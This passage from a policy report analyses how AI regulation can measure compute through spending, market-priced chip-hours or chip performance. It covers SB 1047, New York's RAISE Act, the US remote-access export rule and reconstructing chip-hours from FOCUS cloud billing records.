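| Average minimum for the three clouds, per quarter | $8.6 billion | 285 |
| Compute cost in the third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | 329 |
| Average minimum for Microsoft alone, per quarter | $1.7 billion | 56 |
| Average compute cost per quarter in the first half of 2025 | About $1.2 billion | 38 |

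This report uses Anthropic's compute cost in place of its invoices, which are not public. The value of the capacity it used isn't public either, but if Anthropic had used only 1% of the computing it paid for in the third quarter, that would still have been worth about $99 million. All four sums therefore put Anthropic in the top tier of a two-tier scheme such as Egan and Heim's, so working out which sum is the most accurate would not change its tier.

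The contract total is also the earliest sign of future spending, as with OpenAI's Azure commitment. Anthropic signed its Microsoft contract in November 2025, a year before the contract period began.

Cash receipts are the exception, because if Broadcom judged customers by the cash it received for rent, it could put one leasing billions of dollars' worth of chips in the lowest tier.

Anthropic is an easy case because of its size. At $3 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^25 operations, the level Anthropic now suggests for models from large developers, would cost between $12 million and $39 million. The regulator's $30 million threshold is within that range, so for a customer spending about that much, an ordinary discount or an unused commitment could determine whether the provider carries out a full check. backslashN worries that amounts of computing too small for anyone to monitor may soon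 be enough to train dangerous models, if they aren't already.

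## California's SB 1047 and other legal thresholds set in dollars

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. One of its tests valued the computing used to train a model at market prices, so a developer's discounts and credits didn't affect the result. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but its $100 million threshold has since reappeared in a New York law and a proposed federal law.

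### Computing at the market price

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have applied to "covered models". Until 2027, these would mainly have been models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The developer of a covered model would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

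The developer had to calculate the cost "using the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". For a known number of chip-hours, the sum is:

imputed cost = chip-hours × average market price per chip-hour

Suppose three developers each use 100 million H100-hours to train a model when the average market price is $2.50 per H100-hour. One rents its chips at that price, another pays with cloud credits from an investor, and a third owns its chips and has no cloud bill. The imputed cost is $250 million for all three.

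Someone still has to work out the number of chip-hours before multiplying it by the market price, so a regulator who had only a bill could not apply the test.

The final text also based fines on market prices, capping them at 10% of the imputed cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. An earlier version based them on the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 analysis, *SB 1047*. Under that wording, a developer that had trained on free credits could have argued for a small fine on the grounds that its costs were small.

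The committee's amendments also based the price on the start of training. The previous draft had the developer assess prices "at the time of training", and training can last for months. After the change, a developer that knew how much computing it would need could tell before it began whether the bill applied.

### Where the two tests cross

A new model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost. Together these work out to 10^18 operations per dollar. When a dollar buys less than that, any model above 10^26 operations also costs more than $100 million, so the dollar test matters only when a dollar buys more.

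The crossing point can also be given as a price for an H100. The chip's peak speed is 989 trillion operations a second, and in this example it does useful work at 40% of that speed (its utilisation).

989 trillion × 40% × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.42 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour

10^26 ÷ (1.42 × 10^18) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

$100 million ÷ 70 million chip-hours ≈ $1.42 per chip-hour

| Average price per H100-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Size above which SB 1047 applied |
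|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.8 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $1.42 | $100 million | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| $2.74 | $192 million | 5.2 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| $6.88 | $483 million | 2.1 × 10^25 | 10^26 |

The dollar test matters only at prices below $1.42, where a model can exceed 10^26 operations and still cost too little for the bill to apply. In mid-October 2026 the index of actual H100 transactions stood at $2.74, so on these assumptions the operations test alone would have set the boundary.

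Requiring both tests protects smaller developers when prices rise. SB 1047 would have exempted every new model below 10^26 operations, however expensive chips became.

The bill had lower thresholds for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That many operations would cost $10 million at about 47 cents per H100-hour, which is far below any H100 price in 2026, so the cost test would have excluded hardly anyone who met the compute test.

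### Which market, which chip, whose estimate

The final text did not define the "average market price". A developer could have used list prices, long-term contract prices or spot prices, from either the large clouds or the specialists. A run of 70 million H100-hours would cost about $190 million at the transaction index price of October 2026, $250 million at the median advertised rate, and $480 million at AWS's list price.

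The bill did not specify a chip either. At Google's prices for reserved dates and 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations would cost about $365 million on H100s and $143 million on TPU v6e chips. At Google's lowest TPU v6e rate, the cost would fall to $102 million. A developer using TPUs would have preferred TPU prices to an average across all chips, and the bill's text gave no clear basis for rejecting that choice.

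The number of chip-hours also depends on the developer's methods. Heim and Koessler's estimate of 39 million H100-hours for 10^26 operations implies that each chip runs at 72% of its 16-bit peak speed, or 36% of its 8-bit peak. At that speed, the two tests coincide at a price of $2.57 per chip-hour instead of $1.42. With Heim and colleagues' estimate of 130 million chip-hours, they coincide at 77 cents. If developers could use their own chip-hours in the calculation, the bill might have covered a wasteful developer but not an efficient one that used the same number of operations.

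Together, these choices allow a very wide range of cost estimates. With 39 million chip-hours at AWS's lowest spot price, the run costs $76 million, and the bill would not have covered the model. With 130 million at AWS's list price, it costs $894 million. The lowest spot price is a poor estimate of the average price, and a developer using the October 2026 transaction index would have been above $100 million even with 39 million chip-hours. But the bill relied on the cost "as reasonably assessed by the developer", who had an interest in a low figure. To challenge it, California's attorney general would have had to show that the assessment was unreasonable. The state could have avoided most such disputes by publishing a price for each type of chip every quarter.

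### Inflation and cheaper computing

From January 2026, SB 1047 would have raised its $100 million threshold each year in line with California's consumer price index. This would have kept the threshold's value constant in terms of what households buy, but the price of computing can fall even when groceries and rent become more expensive.

Suppose the H100 price has fallen to $1.42, inflation is 3% a year, and the computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the trend that Heim and Koessler cite. After 2.1 years the dollar threshold is $106 million, and the bill applies only above 2.1 × 10^26 operations. After 6.3 years the threshold is $120 million, and a model needs 9.6 × 10^26 operations to reach it. Cheaper computing multiplies the number of operations by eight and indexing to inflation multiplies it by a further 1.2, so indexing adds to the drift. To hold the amount of computing constant,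 the legislature would have had to halve the dollar figure every 2.1 years.

The drift was at least partly intentional. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that the most common criticism of the 10^26 threshold was that it would cover far more than frontier models as computing got cheaper, and that the dollar test was added in response. A threshold that rises with the frontier makes sense if the danger comes from whichever models are most advanced at the time. But if a model of a given ability is dangerous regardless of how many others exist, the threshold should stay fixed, or fall as better algorithms get more from the same amount of computing.

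Under SB 1047, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold from 2027, but not the $100 million threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the legislature might have to change the law if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and models trained with that much compute proved dangerous. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to a later version of the bill, describes the same limit on the agency's power.

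In practice, the agency could have raised the boundary freely but lowered it only a little. If it had chosen 10^25 operations, the level Anthropic now suggests for large developers, the dollar test would still have kept the boundary at 5.2 × 10^25 at a price of $2.74 per H100-hour. Every model over 10^25 operations would have met the dollar test only if the price were above $14.24. The committee thought a 10^25 model could one day cause the kind of harm the bill was meant to prevent.

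### Customer checks and published prices

SB 1047 also included a know-your-customer rule for companies that operate large computing clusters. The rule stayed in the bill from at least March 2024 through the final version, but the legislature dropped related rules on prices.

| Provision | March 2024 | June 2024, with committee amendments | August 2024, as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million test | No | Yes | Yes |
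| Customer checks by cluster operators | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published, uniform prices for clusters | Yes | Yes | No |

Under the version that passed, when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity, business purpose, and means and source of payment, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It had to repeat these steps before each later use on that scale, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's machines. The fine for a first violation was up to $50,000, and fines for related violations could total $10 million.

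The trigger was an amount of computing, so it would have worked equally well whether customers paid with cash, credits or shares. A customer training on an investor's credits, as OpenAI did, would have met it if it used enough computing.

Another weakness of the trigger was that it set no period over which to add up a customer's use. Running continuously at 40% utilisation, about 8,000 H100s perform 10^26 operations in a year and 4,000 do so in two, so a medium-sized customer would eventually pass that threshold just by answering users' questions. The operator also had to decide how much compute would be "sufficient to train a covered model", although the definition of a covered model relied on the developer's assessment of the cost.

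The rule did not cover some clusters large enough for such a training run. It applied to clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second, which is about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic or 51,000 in 8-bit. The 60,000 chips in Heim and colleagues' estimate would meet that threshold in 8-bit but not in 16-bit. A cluster of 20,000 H100s is too small in either format, but it could perform 10^26 operations in about five months.

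The abandoned price rules could have made spend a much better measure of computing. The March version of the bill would have required cluster operators to publish a uniform price schedule for access "at a given level of quality and quantity" and barred unlawful price discrimination, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024). Operators could still have given free or discounted access to public bodies, universities and noncommercial researchers. The rules were meant to give small startups the same opportunities as large companies, according to *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page by the bill's supporters.

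Prices could still have varied with order size, but discounts for large orders would have been public. A regulator with a customer's bill could have looked up the rate and calculated the chip-hours. Unpublished discounts of the kind FTC staff found would have been hard to reconcile with a uniform schedule. Microsoft's credits to OpenAI would have been too, because the exceptions did not cover commercial developers. The version that passed has no price rules, and its numbering skips section 22605.

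### Regulating developers by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that build the most advanced models instead of focusing on individual models. Their sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and suggest that a legislature could count spending on computing alone or combine several tests.

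Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved by reasoning for longer before it answered. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding, and they think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

They also argue that training compute is hard to define. A law would have to specify whether to count the compute a developer uses to generate training data, restart a failed run, or try a technique that doesn't work. States might set different rules, and developers would have an incentive to choose whichever counting method kept them below the threshold.

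Companies and their budgets change more slowly than models, so legislators without technical training can keep a spending threshold up to date. A high threshold also exempts startups and lets regulators concentrate their limited time and expertise on a few firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that such a threshold would not be enough if models well behind the frontier became highly dangerous.

A developer might try to stay under a threshold by splitting its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the tests of common control in banking. They also expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier.

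Their proposal does not settle how to count free or discounted computing. Suppose a developer called Fir pays $400 million for salaries, data and other research costs, and uses an investor's credits for computing with a market value of $900 million. Fir has spent $1.3 billion if the credits count at market value, which puts it over the $1 billion threshold, but only $400 million if just cash counts. The difference matters for a newer company with a generous investor, but makes little difference for the largest developers. OpenAI's research bill from Microsoft alone was more than $10 billion in 2025.

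Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposed a federal law in its 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The rules would apply to a developer that has both trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. ARI wants to limit the rules to a handful of well-resourced companies. Its definition does not account for credits or discounts.

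Ordinary discounts would matter little under ARI's test. At 40% utilisation, a developer that completes a run of 10^26 operations within a year spends over $100 million on that run alone if it pays more than $1.42 per H100-hour, and few customers pay less. Credits are a bigger problem, because a developer could use them to complete the same run without spending any cash.

The test could also take effect late. Suppose a developer with no other training costs that year pays $192 million in equal daily amounts for a 90-day run. Its spending reaches $100 million on day 47, more than halfway through the run. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording avoids this delay by including planned spending.

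### New York's change from compute cost to revenue

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had two $100 million thresholds. In the version the legislature passed in June 2025, a frontier model was mainly one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). A "large developer" had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute to train such models.

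If both sums used the same prices, the second added little, since a single frontier model would put its developer over the second threshold. If the first sum used market value and the second used cash payments, a developer could have trained a frontier model on credits without becoming a large developer.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 with a compute-spending threshold still in it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) shows. LexBlog reported that Hochul had already secured an agreement to replace it. The amendment became law on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

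New York's amended RAISE Act defines large developers as those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the revenue figure matches the one in SB 53, which California passed after the veto of SB 1047. Enforcement in New York starts in January 2027.

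Revenue is easy to audit, and using it avoids any argument over the price of computing. But it is a weaker sign of how much computing a developer has, since a company funded by investors can train a very large model before it sells anything. A cloud provider would also have to ask each customer for the figure, because it isn't in the provider's own records.

The amended act requires more disclosure of ownership than Egan and Heim's scheme. A privately held large developer must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, which would reveal most investments by cloud providers. For a listed developer the threshold is 50%, so Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, would not have to name Amazon or Google.

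### Costs that developers leave out

A developer can also make a model look cheap by counting only part of the work. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported direct costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) objects that this figure left out the cost of R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek had used to teach V3. DeepSeek had not published R1's cost.

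Casper and his co-authors would count all of a project's technical costs and computing, including discarded versions, data generation and any model used as a teacher. They would exempt models and data that anyone can download, and work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from training data. Developers would have to justify their exemptions and estimates in an itemised report that others could audit.

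Their principles do not mention cloud credits but would probably include them. The principles cover resources that a developer gets through partnerships, and treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer. They also allow estimates based on the market value of computing when exact figures are unavailable. The exemption for free resources would not apply, because an investor's credits are not open to everyone.

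Casper and colleagues also want separate thresholds for cost and computing, with either one enough to trigger the rules. Otherwise a developer could stay below one of them by changing its methods. For example, it could cut its spending by replacing expensive human-written data, which uses no computing, with cheap machine-generated data, which uses a lot.

SB 1047 covered a new model only if it met both the 10^26-operation test and the dollar test. If either had been enough, the dollar test would have covered models above 5.2 × 10^25 operations at $2.74 per H100-hour, and above 2.1 × 10^25 at $6.88. At $1, the boundary would have been 10^26 operations, compared with 1.4 × 10^26 when both tests are required. An either-or rule therefore keeps falling prices from raising the boundary above 10^26, but it covers smaller models when a shortage raises prices.

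### From developers to cloud customers

The case for measuring in dollars is weaker for a cloud customer than for a developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan object to using training compute, which a cloud provider does not have to measure. The provider's meter records the chip-hours used for failed runs, experiments and data generation, and no one has to decide whether they belong to a particular model. It also records the computing that a model like o1 uses to reason.

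The argument about small firms does apply to customer checks, but a threshold in any unit can exempt them if it is high enough. The burden is also lighter, because a customer check involves some questions and documents, whereas SB 1047 would have required protocols, tests and annual audits.

Counting planned spending would be useful for customers too, as would tests of common control, which would let a provider add together the accounts of related companies. Dollars may also be the best unit for customers who buy answers from another company's model through the cloud. Casper and colleagues point out that such a buyer often doesn't know how much computing it has used, but its costs are clear.

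Omitted costs are still a problem when a customer splits its work between providers, for example by training a teacher model on one cloud and the model it sells on another. Using market prices would not fix this, because each provider can value only the compute it supplied.

If a legislature wanted a dollar threshold for customer checks, it could adapt SB 1047's method. The regulator would publish an hourly price for each type of chip, and providers would multiply each customer's metered chip-hours by that price, so discounts, credits and equity deals would not affect the result. A customer using TPU v6e chips would still look less than half as large as one doing the same work on H100s, because the TPUs are much cheaper. The regulator could correct that by setting one price per operation for all chips, which would make the dollar threshold equivalent to a threshold in operations.

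## The US remote-access rule of November 2026, which counts chip performance

A regulator can also ignore prices and count chip performance. The United States has done this since 19 November 2026, under a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting American AI chips they are not allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued it as an interim final rule, which means it is in force while BIS collects comments.

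TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes the trade the rule targets. Firms such as Megaspeed International built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, then sold the computing to Chinese technology companies. US export controls did not bar this, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing cloud computing was not an export.

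The new rule controls the shipment of chips, and whether a supplier needs a licence depends on who will use them. Renting out chips still doesn't count as an export. Controlling shipment is probably why the rule counts chip performance, since a supplier shipping a chip knows how fast it is but not what anyone will pay to rent it.

### What needs a licence

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will give certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. These are companies headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau, and their subsidiaries anywhere. TPP (total processing performance) is US export controls' measure of a chip's computing speed, and aggregate TPP is the total for all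 the chips. The bureau will judge applications case by case.

The duty can also arise after delivery. Suppose a data centre in Japan buys 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers and later rents 800 of them to Ginkgo, a company headquartered in Shanghai. The original sale needed no licence under this control, but the data centre needs one before it gives Ginkgo access. Morrison Foerster notes that the duty applies even to a chip holder that took no part in the original sale. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

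The control covers exports, shipments between foreign countries, and transfers within a foreign country. A chip that stays in the United States goes through none of these, so Ginkgo could apparently rent the same 800 H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a licence. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required only an identity check for that rental.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt from this second requirement if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

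### From TPP to chips

A chip's TPP is its peak speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. It is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, but each number is half as long, so the TPP is the same. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the highest one counts. The calculation excludes the faster speeds that manufacturers quote for sparse data, in which many of the numbers are zero.

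12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3

A customer therefore needs 759 H100s to exceed the threshold. H100s usually come eight to a machine, so that means 95 machines, or 760 chips. The table below gives the equivalent for other chips, with the cost of one day at the prices AWS and Google charge for reserved dates.

| Chip and provider | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 | Cost of one day |
|---|---|---|---|
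| A100 with 40 GB of memory, AWS | 4,992 | 2,404 | $85,000 |
| H100, AWS | 15,824 | 759 | $95,000 |
| H200, AWS | 15,824 | 759 | $109,000 |
| B200, AWS | 36,000 | 334 | $99,000 |
| TPU v6e, Google | 14,688 | 817 | $37,000 |

Nvidia also sells chips from the B200's generation, Blackwell, in racks of 72. Each of these chips is slightly faster, at about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so a rack scores 2.88 million. Four racks total just under the threshold, and five exceed it.

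TPP measures a chip's usefulness imperfectly. Nvidia gave the newer B300 much faster 4-bit arithmetic, up to about 15,000 trillion operations a second, which raises its score to 60,000, so about 200 B300s reach the threshold. But the B300 is no faster than the B200 in 16-bit arithmetic, so two customers training in that format, one on each chip, could do the same work with very different scores. TPP also doesn't include memory, which is why the H100 and H200 score the same.

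The threshold of 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations a second, or about 760 H100s, is low compared with others in this field. The customer checks in California's SB 1047 applied only to clusters about 133 times as large. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would need just over a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. BIS describes the threshold as a level of computing that can be used for "training or running" advanced models. A customer just above it could more realistically run or fine-tune a model than train a frontier model from scratch.

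### The same duty at every price

If Ginkgo rents 760 H100s for a year, it gets about 6.66 million chip-hours. The bill depends on the contract. This example uses the American prices from the earlier comparison.

| How Ginkgo pays | Price per chip-hour | Bill for the year | Aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, three-year commitment | $2.97 | $19.8 million | 12.03 million |
| AWS, list price | $6.88 | $45.8 million | 12.03 million |
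| Google, list price | $11.06 | $73.6 million | 12.03 million |
| Credits from an investor | $0 | $0 | 12.03 million |

The data centre needs a licence in all four cases. A rule with a spending threshold of $40 million a year would have covered Ginkgo at either list price, but not on the three-year commitment or on credits. Shares given for computing, a minimum payment or a loan from the chip supplier would not change the TPP count either.

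An ordinary startup grant could not pay for a year at this scale, but a customer can cross the threshold without a year of use. At AWS's list price, $1 million in credits would run 760 H100s for eight days, and that capacity would be over the threshold from the first hour.

Aster and Birch's regulator, who wanted full checks on customers using at least 10 million chip-hours a quarter, would not have checked Ginkgo at all. Ginkgo's 760 chips supply about 1.7 million chip-hours a quarter, and even at Google's list price they would cost $18.4 million, below the regulator's $30 million threshold. A foreign-policy rule aimed at a few countries can use a much lower threshold than a rule for every cloud customer because it covers far fewer customers.

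### A week counts the same as a year

BIS writes of "significant volumes of compute", but TPP measures the rate at which chips can compute, and the threshold doesn't specify a period. A customer can therefore exceed it while doing very little computing, or do a great deal of computing and stay below it.

| Access | Aggregate TPP | Chip-hours | Bill at $3 per chip-hour | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
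| 5,000 H100s for a day | 79.1 million | 120,000 | $360,000 | Yes |
| 760 H100s for a week | 12.0 million | 128,000 | $383,000 | Yes |
| 760 H100s for a year | 12.0 million | 6.7 million | $20 million | Yes |
| 750 H100s for three years | 11.9 million | 19.7 million | $59 million | No |

The customer in the last row gets 154 times as much computing as the one that rents 760 chips for a week, yet its data centre needs no licence. Either chip-hours or spend would rank these two customers correctly. Spend would do so even with large discounts, since the prices compared earlier differ by less than a factor of six.

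Measuring capacity does identify large customers sooner than a running total, because the provider knows that a customer is over the threshold as soon as it assigns the machines. A customer with a large cluster can also finish a training run before anyone would question a quarterly total.

Idle chips are a harder case, but Morrison Foerster describes the test as one of "access", which suggests that machines reserved for Ginkgo count even when switched off. A count of chip-hours supplied would include those machines too. The provider would need records of when the machines were running to separate idle chips from busy ones. Spend would not show the difference if Ginkgo owed the same amount whether or not it used the chips.

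Nor is it obvious how to count chips that customers share. Suppose Ginkgo uses 2,400 H100s for eight hours every night, while the data centre's Japanese customers are asleep. Its peak capacity is 38 million TPP. The average comes from its chip-hours:

average TPP = chip-hours × TPP per chip ÷ hours in the period

Over a full day, this gives 12.7 million, also above the threshold. With 2,000 chips, the average would be 10.5 million and the peak 31.6 million, so whether the data centre needed a licence would depend on which figure counted.

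An earlier US rule did combine TPP with a period of time. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has now rescinded, included an exception that capped the TPP each recipient could receive in a calendar year, according to JD Supra. Shipments of 3,200,000 TPP or more, about 200 H100s, required advance notice to BIS. But the annual cap applied to chips delivered during the year, and it counted a chip delivered in January the same as one delivered in December.

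### Which machines to add together

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster explains that sites are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If Ginkgo rents 400 H100s at each of two sites, each site supplies 6.3 million TPP. The operator needs a licence only if the sites are linked, because their combined 12.7 million then counts towards the threshold.

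This matters most to large cloud companies, which routinely connect their data centres. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to work out whether BIS might treat those sites as one, and to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It expects the threshold and the aggregation method to be key subjects of industry comments.

It is also unclear which customers to add together. BIS's explanation refers to computing for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese startups each rent 100 H100s at the same site. Each has 1.6 million TPP, far below the threshold, but together they have 15.8 million. If the threshold applies to the site's total, the data centre needs a licence even though none of its customers is large. Such a rule would measure the data centre's exposure to China and could not sort individual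 customers into due diligence tiers.

Ginkgo could also split its orders. If it rents 700 H100s from each of three operators whose sites are not linked, each operator supplies 11.1 million TPP and none appears to need a licence, although Ginkgo has 33.2 million TPP in total. Counting chip-hours or dollars has the same weakness when each provider counts only what it supplies.

### Checking the count

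Inspectors can check a TPP figure against the equipment by counting the chips, looking up the score for each model and adding up the scores for all the chips, without seeing a contract or knowing a price. If a site and any sites linked to it together have 758 H100s or fewer and no other advanced chips, the site cannot exceed the threshold, whoever its customers are.

BIS already relies on physical checks in its rule on chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026). An outside laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves the United States. The buyer must also use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorised remote access.

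At a larger site, though, counting chips gives only an upper limit. An inspector who finds 10,000 H100s in Japan cannot tell from the equipment whether Ginkgo has 100 of them or 5,000. The provider's records show which machines it assigned to whom, and the audits of chip-hours that Avellar and Grunewald propose would draw on similar records. Inspectors also have to know where the chips are. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China.

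### Who the customer is and what it is doing

The rule requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers". They must look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, with no minimum stake, unlike in Egan and Heim's ownership check. This search has to come before the count because a data centre can't add up the TPP it supplies to Chinese companies until it knows which customers are Chinese. The rule uses size to determine who needs a licence, whereas Egan and Heim's scheme uses it to determine who gets a full check.

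The data centre may also need to know what the chips are used for, because the rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that suggest products in online shops or posts on social media. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. Suppose Ginkgo rents 1,500 H100s and says that 1,000 of them run its shopping recommendations. If the exempt chips drop out of the count, the other 500 come to 7.9 million TPP and the data centre needs no licence. But Ginkgo could switch the 1,000 chips to training a language model overnight, with no change in its TPP, chip-hours or bill. The data centre would have to rely on Ginkgo's word or find some way to monitor the use.

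The rule's summary and its explanation of the data-centre control don't mention billing records. They also don't set a price, a minimum bill or a way to convert spending into TPP. A data centre therefore can't avoid the licence by showing that a customer paid little.

Bills could still be useful as evidence of what a supplier or data centre knew. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and exporters must keep contracts and financial records for five years. An invoice that lists 95 eight-chip H100 machines for a Shanghai company would make it hard for the operator to deny knowing about the access. A $20 million bill that didn't list the machines would be much weaker evidence, because it could cover a year's use of 760 H100s at a low rate or about 330 at AWS's list price.

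### What could still change

BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could then revise the threshold or how operators add up their sites. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of past deployments "contestable". Companies that relied on the earlier advice about cloud computing have a reason to dispute them.

The politics behind the rule add to the uncertainty. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text. TechSpot reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule "to the bitter end". The department now has to run the licensing system and decide what "linked" means in practice.

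In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS directly regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled technology, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The bill was still pending in early December. If it becomes law, BIS could control chip rentals as well as shipments, and could then set a limit in chip-hours.

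## Rebuilding compute volume from billing records

Discounts and credits change the amount a customer owes, but the provider's billing records still list the machines. The provider can therefore calculate the customer's chip-hours from those records even when the invoice is small or zero.

### What is in a billing record

Cloud providers have long used their own billing formats, which makes it hard for customers to compare clouds. The Joint Development Foundation's *FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification* (2026), or FOCUS, is an open standard that gives providers a common format. FinOps is the industry's name for managing cloud costs. Version 1.4 of FOCUS came out in June 2026, and Microsoft and the GPU cloud Nebius both document how their billing data follow the standard.

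A FOCUS file has one row per charge, and a usage row typically covers an hour or a day. Every row gives four costs.

| Cost | How the provider works it out |
|---|---|
| List cost | Published price × quantity |
| Contracted cost | The customer's negotiated price × quantity, before any commitment discount |
| Effective cost | Cost after all discounts, with prepayments spread over the use they pay for |
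| Billed cost | The amount on this period's invoice |

Each row also has a category. Usage rows cover what the customer consumed. Purchase rows cover commitments and other things the customer bought in advance or on a regular schedule. Credit rows cover allowances such as promotional credits. Taxes and adjustments each have their own category.

In a billing record, the pricing quantity is the amount the provider multiplies by a price, and the consumed quantity is the amount its meter recorded. For H100s, both are likely to be in machine-hours, so the provider has to look up which machine was billed and multiply by its eight chips to get chip-hours.

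### One month with 256 H100s

Suppose a customer called Hazel rents 256 H100s (32 machines) for a 730-hour month, a total of 186,880 chip-hours. The list price is $7 per chip-hour, about what AWS charges. Hazel's negotiated 20% discount lowers the rate to $5.60, and a one-year commitment with monthly payments lowers it further to $4.20. The provider has also given Hazel enough credits to cover the month's invoice.

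The table below adds one term of the deal at a time. The first three costs come from the usage rows alone, and the invoice is the total billed cost across all rows.

| Terms | List cost | Contracted cost | Effective cost | Invoice | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List price | $1,308,000 | $1,308,000 | $1,308,000 | $1,308,000 | 187,000 |
| With the negotiated discount | $1,308,000 | $1,047,000 | $1,047,000 | $1,047,000 | 187,000 |
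| With the commitment | $1,308,000 | $1,047,000 | $785,000 | $785,000 | 187,000 |
| With the credits | $1,308,000 | $1,047,000 | $785,000 | $0 | 187,000 |

The invoice falls at every step and ends at zero. Effective cost falls with each discount but not with the credits, because FOCUS records them in a separate row. Contracted cost reflects only the negotiated discount. List cost and chip-hours stay the same throughout, so either could replace spend as a measure of Hazel's size.

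Anyone using the file has to choose the right rows before adding up a column. Here are the rows for the final step, assuming the provider sells the commitment at its published price.

| Row | List cost | Contracted cost | Effective cost | Billed cost | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase of the month's commitment | $785,000 | $785,000 | $0 | $785,000 | Blank |
| Use of 256 H100s | $1,308,000 | $1,047,000 | $785,000 | $0 | 187,000 |
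| Credit | −$785,000 | −$785,000 | −$785,000 | −$785,000 | Blank |
| All rows | $1,308,000 | $1,047,000 | $0 | $0 | 187,000 |

The usage row has a billed cost of zero because the payment is already in the purchase row. Azure's data follow the same rule, according to Microsoft's *conformance full report*.

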